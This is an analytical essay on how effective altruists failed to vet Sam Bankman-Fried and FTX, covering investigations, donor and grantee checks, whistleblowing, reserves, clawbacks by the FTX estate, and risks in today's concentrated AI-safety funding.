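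That is good evidence on a narrow point, but it doesn't settle whether leaders ignored signs that Bankman-Fried was dishonest. EV published no further findings, citing legal privilege and the confidentiality of people who had spoken to the investigators. In *Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV* (Kagan, 2024), Rebecca Kagan, who had resigned from EV's American board, wrote that Mintz had dealt mainly with the charity's legal exposure. She believes that some leaders had warning signs about Bankman-Fried but ignored them and promoted him. Kagan was an insider, but she gave no details, so outsiders can't check her claim either.

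The public still doesn't know who read the Slack warning, or what Beckstead checked before he agreed to run the Future Fund. The investigation also delayed MacAskill's reply to TIME. He says he had a post ready in March 2023, but Mintz strongly opposed publishing it because it might influence other witnesses.

The Charity Commission, a British regulator, held a separate inquiry into EV's UK charity. Effective Ventures (2024) reported that the inquiry found no wrongdoing and that the Commission praised the trustees for acting quickly to protect the charity's assets. This praise is for how the trustees handled the crisis, so it is little evidence of how well anyone had vetted Bankman-Fried beforehand.

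### The investors who missed it

FTX had raised about $2 billion from outside investors, including roughly $200 million from Sequoia and $100 million each from SoftBank and the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan. Many effective altruists asked how they could have caught a fraud that these professionals missed.

Jeff Kaufman, who blogs as jefftk, accepts part of this defence. He thinks most of the red flags that people listed afterwards were weak. FTX was a very profitable crypto company with young founders and an office in the Bahamas. That was reason to look closely, but an honest company could have fitted the same description.

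However, Kaufman also argues that the movement had far more to lose than any investor. A venture capital fund expects many of its investments to fail, and Sequoia risked only its stake in FTX and some embarrassment. A fund that spends months checking each company may also lose the best deals to faster rivals. Effective altruists risked losing the grants they were counting on, and because they had lent Bankman-Fried their reputation, it could end up worse than if they had never met him.

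Having more to lose doesn't help anyone detect a fraud, but it does make it worth spending more on checks. Kaufman notes that the movement included people who evaluate companies for a living, and that it could also have hired outsiders. He suspects that nobody did such an evaluation because it wasn't anyone's job. He isn't sure that more vetting would have prevented the theft.

According to Lewis, some investors also knew that FTX had no chief financial officer and pressed Bankman-Fried to hire one. He refused, and they invested anyway. They evidently thought the possible returns justified the risk, so their investment was poor evidence that FTX had proper controls. But MacAskill lists the backing of leading venture capitalists among the reasons he stopped worrying about the 2018 dispute. Lewis had also vouched for Bankman-Fried. The two first met because a friend of Lewis's was considering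 an investment and wanted his opinion of Bankman-Fried's character. Lewis encouraged the friend to invest.

### How doubters disappear

In January 2022, the trader Ricki Heicklen came close to joining a new crypto firm in the Bahamas that Bankman-Fried was funding. She recounts in the magazine Asterisk that she had decided to leave the trading firm Jane Street for it. A family friend, a lawyer who had worked on the Madoff lawsuits, was alarmed by what she told him. She sent her new employers a few dozen questions that came out of their conversations, thinking they would find them useful. A few hours later, they told her not to come in the next day.

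The firm said that her skills didn't fit the job and that she wanted more formal plans than it did. Heicklen agrees that she lacked the operations experience the role required, so her questions may not have been the only reason she left. Her departure meant the firm no longer had the one person known to have asked them.

The same thing happened on a larger scale in 2018. The people most troubled by Bankman-Fried's conduct left, and he rebuilt Alameda with those who trusted him more or minded less. Alameda's staff therefore trusted him more on average, even if nobody who stayed had changed their mind. New recruits then met only colleagues who thought well of him.

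This can badly mislead a visitor. Suppose a firm has 30 employees, and everyone who comes across something alarming leaves. Each employee has a 10% chance of doing so if the firm is honest and a 50% chance if it is dishonest. A visitor to the dishonest firm will meet about 15 people, who all sincerely tell her that they have seen nothing wrong.

What they say should not change her odds of fraud, because everyone still working at an honest firm would say the same thing. If she treats them as 15 independent witnesses, she will mistakenly divide those odds by 1.8 (0.9/0.5) for each one, or by about 6,700 altogether. She would learn much more by asking how many people had left and why.

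Some doubters come back. Heicklen kept her distance from EA for a few months, but in May 2022 she needed a job and bought a plane ticket to Nassau. Within two weeks of the trip she was working for a nonprofit funded by the FTX Foundation. She now wonders whether she would have paid more attention to her suspicions if the incentives had been weaker.

### What each check could have shown by 2022

MacAskill says that several people with job offers from the FTX Foundation consulted early Alameda staff who had left, and that, as far as he knows, none of those former staff advised against working for Bankman-Fried. By 2022, a general question about his character would often have got a mild answer, perhaps that he was unpleasant to work for but had been proved right.

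A better check would have been to ask what happened at Alameda in 2018, including what it told investors about the missing Ripple and what its executives had written before they confronted Bankman-Fried. The answers could have shown that close colleagues had accused him of lying about money. That would have been a good reason not to vouch for him to Musk, although it wouldn't have revealed any theft from FTX's customers.

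FTX's audited accounts were less useful than they sounded, because the auditors had not been asked to assess its internal controls, which include the rules about who can move money and who checks them. The commenter who had estimated a 10% risk gave the audit as one reason for worrying less.

A better test would have been whether FTX held as much money and crypto as it owed its customers, in accounts that Alameda couldn't access. Bank statements and a full list of customer balances might well have exposed the fraud, since some deposits had gone straight into Alameda's bank account. Alameda's balance sheet would have helped too. FTX filed for bankruptcy nine days after a version of that balance sheet reached the press in November 2022.

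Effective altruists had no power to demand any of these documents. Bankman-Fried could have refused, which would still have been informative, or produced false ones. A charity's only sanction would have been to turn down his money.

The easiest check was to ask who supervised Bankman-Fried. FTX had no working board, risk department or chief financial officer, and MacAskill thinks that knowing this would have helped much more than pooling people's opinions of him. Lewis quotes Bankman-Fried as saying that the main requirement for directors was that they "don't mind DocuSigning at three a.m." Ownership records would also have shown that he controlled both the exchange and a firm that traded on it. None of this proves theft, but it shows that nobody at FTX was in a position to stop him if he decided to take customers' money.

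## Lessons proposed for vetting, funding and group judgement

Within days of the bankruptcy, effective altruists were proposing reforms, often in a single sentence, such as "someone should have demanded an audit." In *Proposals for reform should come with detailed stories*, Eric Neyman (2022) argued that claims about what people should have done must meet three conditions. The expected benefits of the proposed action must outweigh its costs, given what people knew at the time. The action must be realistic in a movement where nobody can give orders. The claim must also come with a fairly detailed, plausible story of how the action would have led to a significantly better outcome.

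Neyman thought most proposals lacked such a story, and he used the audit as his example. If the people Bankman-Fried was recruiting to run his foundation had asked for one, he could have agreed to a basic audit that found nothing, or refused. If they had then turned down the jobs, he would have hired someone slightly worse. The story starts to become plausible only if they also announce his refusal and persuade EA organisations to shun his money. Even then, Neyman thought the organisations might well have eventually taken it.

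He doubted audits partly because he guessed that the money had moved to Alameda after the foundation was set up, in which case an early audit would have found nothing. Prosecutors later dated the fraud from 2019, which makes that guess look wrong. But he was right that FTX already had audited accounts, and that Bankman-Fried would have had a chance to hide evidence while negotiating a new audit. In May 2026 the accounting firm Prager Metis agreed to pay almost $11.8 million to people who lost money on the exchange, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fenwick & West to Pay $54 Million in FTX Collapse Settlement* (2026). The settlement is a reason to ask what an audit covered before relying on it, though it doesn't prove that the auditors were careless.

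Hardly any of the proposals pass Neyman's test if a "better outcome" means that Bankman-Fried steals less, but several pass if it means that the theft does less damage to EA.

### Checks on donors and grantees

Neyman's favourite proposal came from a commenter on his post, who wanted an organisation to evaluate donors the way GiveWell evaluates charities. It would publish what a donor likes to fund, how much influence he wants, how he made his money, how likely the money is to disappear and what he declined to disclose. Nobody would have to refuse a grant, but applicants could make backup plans.

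An evaluator could have helped without discovering the fraud. In early 2022 it could have reported that the Future Fund's money came from one man's stake in a young crypto business with no chief financial officer. Neyman doubted that people with no other source of funding would have listened. The evaluator would also have needed a funder, and an obvious candidate in 2022 would have been the Future Fund, which it would have had to assess.

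Effective Ventures adopted a more modest check. Zachary Robinson, who became chief executive of its American charity in January 2023, describes it in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (2024). The organisation now looks into the background of anyone who gives, or seems likely to give, more than $50,000. Its screening tool relies mainly on existing legal investigations and reports of misbehaviour, so Bankman-Fried would probably have passed in 2021. Robinson thinks the process would be unlikely to uncover a fraud like FTX. He says that would have taken at least an audit by financial experts.

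EV also now gives more weight to judgements of a donor's character, even without evidence of a crime. This might have mattered with FTX, because the 2018 complaints were about character. But it only works if someone passes such complaints on and someone else believes them. Ben West's *Some Comments on the Recent FTX TIME Article* (2023) argues that it is fragile to rely only on getting better at noticing warning signs. He prefers due diligence that happens whether or not anybody is worried.

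Asking for references from people who left is a good example of a routine check. With a few phone calls, the Future Fund's recruits could have asked the executives who quit Alameda about specific events there, rather than whether Bankman-Fried was good to work for. This check passes Neyman's test only as a way to protect EA's reputation.

Checks on grantees are easier to enforce than checks on donors. In *The FTX crisis highlights a deeper cultural problem within EA* (2022), James Fodor lists a 2009 theft of more than $100,000 from the Singularity Institute, an early AI-safety organisation, and poor financial records in 2018 at 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. A funder can ask such organisations for accounts and withhold the next payment until it gets them.

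Conflict-of-interest rules cover people who have roles with both the funder and the recipient of a grant. The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) noted that one trustee of EV's British charity ran the FTX Foundation and another advised the Future Fund. It was sometimes unclear whom they were acting for. The charity began requiring new trustees to disclose possible conflicts only in October 2022, a month before the collapse. The Commission found no evidence that unmanaged conflicts had affected the FTX grants, so stricter rules might not have changed any decision about them. Such rules could still have made trustees without FTX ties responsible for asking how much the charity depended on Bankman-Fried.

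EV's board members now declare conflicts whenever they vote. Robinson is slightly worried that they recuse themselves too often, which deprives the board of people who know the subject.

Some effective altruists wanted the movement to avoid crypto money. Neyman objected that nobody could stop individuals from taking it. A critic replied that the movement had done nothing to discourage FTX from associating itself with EA, and asked whether the damage would have been as great if Bankman-Fried had been "a mere anonymous donor".

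That suggests a less demanding rule, under which charities take the money and disclose it but don't praise the donor. Charities could have accepted FTX grants while keeping Bankman-Fried off their boards and out of their publicity. A few donors who want recognition might give less. Charities would still need to disclose donations, because a secret donor can influence a charity without outsiders noticing. Limiting praise passes Neyman's test fairly easily as a way to protect EA's reputation, though it would probably have protected few FTX customers.

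### Who checked, and who can object

The easiest proposal for improving group judgement is to ask anyone who vouches for a founder what they checked themselves. If effective altruists had asked this about FTX in 2021, they would probably have found many people relying on Sequoia and on each other, as in the example of the four endorsements. They couldn't have concluded from this that FTX was a fraud, but they would have had less reason to be confident in it.

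A newcomer to EA, commenting on Fodor's post, explained why informal warnings stop working as a movement grows. News of suspicious behaviour spreads in a small group because everyone knows everyone, but in a large group a dishonest person can move to a different crowd. A written channel for warnings would partly replace the gossip.

If the Alameda executives had given their 2018 document to someone who didn't depend on Bankman-Fried, that person could plausibly have shown the accusation that he lied about money to people the Future Fund was recruiting over three years later. But Bankman-Fried could have threatened to sue, and recruits might have discounted the document because he had since become so successful. Anyone keeping such records would also have to let the accused reply, since some accusations are false.

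EV has made its whistleblowing policy easier to find and added several people whom staff can approach, some more involved in EA than others. Staff can also write anonymously to the boards. EV doesn't promise absolute confidentiality, because an investigation may require revealing who raised a concern. The policy is useful for EV's employees, but it wouldn't have covered the people who walked out of Alameda, because they worked for a different organisation.

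Whistleblowers who live on grants are hard to protect. A law or policy can forbid an employer from firing a whistleblower, but a grantmaker can decline to renew a grant without giving a reason. Ricki Heicklen lost her new job within hours of sending her questions, and whatever her employers' reasons were, others could easily have concluded that asking questions was risky. A warning channel therefore needs money from someone other than the people it might receive warnings about, which is hard to arrange in a movement with two or three large donors.

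*If EA community building could be net negative, what follows* argues that leaders of social movements tend to overvalue measures that increase their own control. Deference to leaders makes this worse. A central donor evaluator or complaints office could increase leaders' control, so it matters who appoints the people running it.

EV's boards used to favour philosophy and familiarity with EA, but now put more weight on operational experience. Robinson thinks EA organisations often underrate experience, particularly in law and finance. One reader of his post had believed the same and made a spreadsheet of EV's major problems to prove it, but found that outside experts had done better than effective altruists in some cases and worse in about as many others. Another reader replied that experts who arrive after insiders have created a problem will naturally struggle. That is a fair objection,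 so the spreadsheet can't be used to judge how well the experts would have done if EV had hired them earlier.

### Fodor, burner and the cost of trusting less

Fodor sees FTX as part of a pattern. He argues that EA organisations were often started by ambitious young people with little experience, who relied on personal trust and neglected records, outside audits and clear lines of responsibility. He wants organisations to be able to say who answers to whom, how they make decisions, and how people with little power can complain about powerful people.

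The pseudonymous writer burner instead warned effective altruists, in *Wrong lessons from the FTX catastrophe* (2022), against drawing hasty conclusions and giving too much credit to people who had long disliked the movement. Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist who supported the post, added that a swindler is sometimes "just a bad actor who fools people", whose success need not reveal anything about an organisation's culture.

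Another commenter answered with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. If a disaster like FTX was more likely under the critics' view than under the movement's own, the disaster is evidence for the critics' view, however unpleasant the critics are. The commenter also warned that, after the event, people read vague old predictions as more specific than they were.

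Both sides have a point. If poor governance doubles the chance that a movement suffers such a disaster, then one disaster doubles the odds that its governance is poor. Someone who started at even odds should move to two to one, or 67%. That justifies inspecting the organisations, but not assuming that everything about them is bad.

Fodor's stronger evidence is his list of earlier failures, which doesn't depend on FTX. He admits that he has no data on whether EA does worse than comparable movements. Most of his examples concern how charities managed themselves. Better boards would have made those charities more resilient when FTX collapsed in November 2022, but would have given them no authority over FTX.

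Trust also saves a lot of work. It lets a funder support a researcher within a week, and lets colleagues share half-formed ideas without legal precautions. Fodor agrees that small local groups don't need elaborate procedures. It makes sense to reserve demanding checks for people who control a lot of money or on whom many others depend.

Acting on suspicion can also go wrong. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Staff revolted, and he was back within days. Some effective altruists noted that the lesson here seemed to be the opposite of the one from FTX, because the directors had acted on their doubts about a powerful founder and lost. The directors would probably have done better with evidence they could show to other people, which is another argument for written records.

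### Surviving a donor's failure

Charities can prepare for losing a donor without suspecting the donor of wrongdoing. *How could we have avoided this* points out that effective altruists knew Bankman-Fried held a very large share of the movement's wealth, so they ought to have known that anything that ruined him would be catastrophic for them too.

A hypothetical charity spends $2 million a year, all of it from one donor. In any year, there is a 5% chance that the donor stops giving because of bankruptcy, a lawsuit or a change of interests. The chance of losing him within three years is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. If the charity would need nine months to find new money, it should hold $1.5 million in reserve, even if its director is certain that the donor is honest.

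If five donors each gave $400,000, and each independently had the same 5% risk, the charity would be more likely to lose at least one donor, with a 54% chance over three years. But its chance of losing three or more, and so more than half its income, would be only about 2%. That figure assumes the donors fail independently, and the risk from five people who all made their money in crypto would be much closer to the risk from one donor.

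Keeping reserves and having a mix of donors pass Neyman's test better than the other proposals on the list. In 2022 some EV projects spent money that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid, which Robinson calls a clear mistake. EV has since set a minimum reserve for projects and rules for when they may spend. *Post-FTX reflections from a random EA* describes individuals who made decisions based on the large sums pledged to EA. It suggests presenting such pledges as one possible future and describing the others too.

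The main drawback of a reserve is that the money in it isn't helping anyone yet. Donors may dislike that, and a charity with only one donor can't build a reserve unless that donor agrees to fund it.

Grantees can lose a donor without any fraud. Berger (2024) announced in *An update from Good Ventures* that the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, would stop funding several areas. Grantees in those areas had to look for money elsewhere.

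### Clawbacks

When a donor turns out to be a fraud, a charity loses future grants, and the bankrupt estate may also claw back past ones. A supplier that sold FTX something in good faith at a fair price can usually keep the payment, but a charity normally gave FTX nothing of equal value in return for a gift, so its good faith is a weaker defence. The hypothetical charity above could face a claim for two years of grants, or $4 million, after spending nearly all of the money.

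EV's two charities paid the FTX estate $26,786,503, as Robinson announced in *EV updates*. This was everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The British charity paid about $4.2 million and the American charity about $22.5 million. Soon after the collapse, the British trustees had set aside their remaining FTX money and asked the National Crime Agency for legal protection before dealing with it. According to Robinson, the settlement money came either from FTX originally or from donors who knew they were funding the settlement.

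AI-safety groups also had to deal with the estate, or with their consciences:

- The Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make advanced AI systems safe, said in late 2022 that it would return a $1.25 million grant.
- The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university researchers, returned all its FTX funds.
- Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, had received around $4 million and spent almost all of it by the time FTX collapsed. It says it offered a large part of its assets and cash, and that the estate rejected this without a counter-offer. Lightcone ran out of money in early 2023.
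- The Center for AI Safety received money from FTX between May and September 2022. In October 2023 the estate asked a court for help in getting documents about the payments, as PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* reported.

The estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without going to court, according to a passage quoted in the post *FTX examiner report*. Its author knew of many recipients of less than $50,000 who had also received demand letters. The deadline for new suits passed in November 2024, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*. Grantees who had neither been sued nor agreed to extend the deadline should have been safe since then.

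### What changed

EV replaced every member of both its boards and hired chief executives, lawyers and more experienced finance staff. The Charity Commission found that the British charity had not followed its financial policies or reviewed them regularly as its income grew, and that it had since fixed the problem. Robinson says EV made these reforms on its own initiative, before the Commission reported.

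The largest change was the decision to break up EV. About a dozen projects shared its legal identity, so a legal claim against one threatened them all. For months, EV also followed legal advice to restrict what any project's staff could say about FTX. Robinson is unsure whether the policy was a mistake, but thinks it seriously damaged the movement's ability to work out what had happened. Separate charities can decide for themselves whether to take the legal risk of speaking. EV announced the break-up in late 2023 and expected it to take a year or two, but the Centre for Effective Altruism was still part of EV when it published *Building sustainable momentum*, its report on 2025.

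Critics also wanted a public investigation, and some complained that people were carrying on much as before. Robinson opposes an investigation, noting that the Mintz investigation and related work cost more than $750,000 in legal fees. He also expects that people with damaging information would talk only if the details were kept private, which would leave the public report too vague to persuade anyone. His prediction is reasonable, but he heads an organisation that the investigation would examine. His argument also doesn't resolve Rebecca Kagan's claim that leaders ignored warning signs.

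Surveys suggest a moderate loss of trust. In December 2022, over 30% of the effective altruists surveyed by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, said they had substantially lost trust in EA's public figures or leaders, although most still trusted its organisations. Average satisfaction with the community fell from 6.99 out of 10 then to 6.77 about a year later. People who had left in disgust were less likely to answer, so the true fall was probably larger. In its report on 2025, CEA saw signs that EA's public reputation had stabilised, but didn't attribute this to its own efforts.

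### AI-safety funding now

AI-safety charities still depend on a few donors. The largest philanthropic funder is Moskovitz and Tuna's Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Jaan Tallinn, an early Alameda backer, is the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another important funder. Each funder's exact share is uncertain because funders classify grants differently.

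A third source could become larger than either. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that all the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Staff had also pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company had promised to match. A stock-market listing makes such shares easier to sell, though insiders usually have to wait before they can trade. Until the donors sell and give, a charity has only a pledge whose value moves with the share price.

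The comparison with FTX is about dependence and shared identity, and doesn't imply that anyone at Anthropic is committing fraud. Some of Anthropic's founders and early employees have long-standing ties to effective altruism, and they know many of the people who may apply for their money. A charity that studies the risks of Anthropic's models could come to rely on donors whose wealth depends on those models selling well. Even if everyone involved were honest, the charity would need the conflict-of-interest rules that EV lacked in early 2022.

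The three sources also share some exposure to AI companies. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz invested in it too. Moskovitz has a separate fortune from Facebook, which makes him less dependent on AI companies. But a steep fall in their value could shrink all three sources at once, so a charity funded by all of them may still need reserves as large as those of a charity with one donor.
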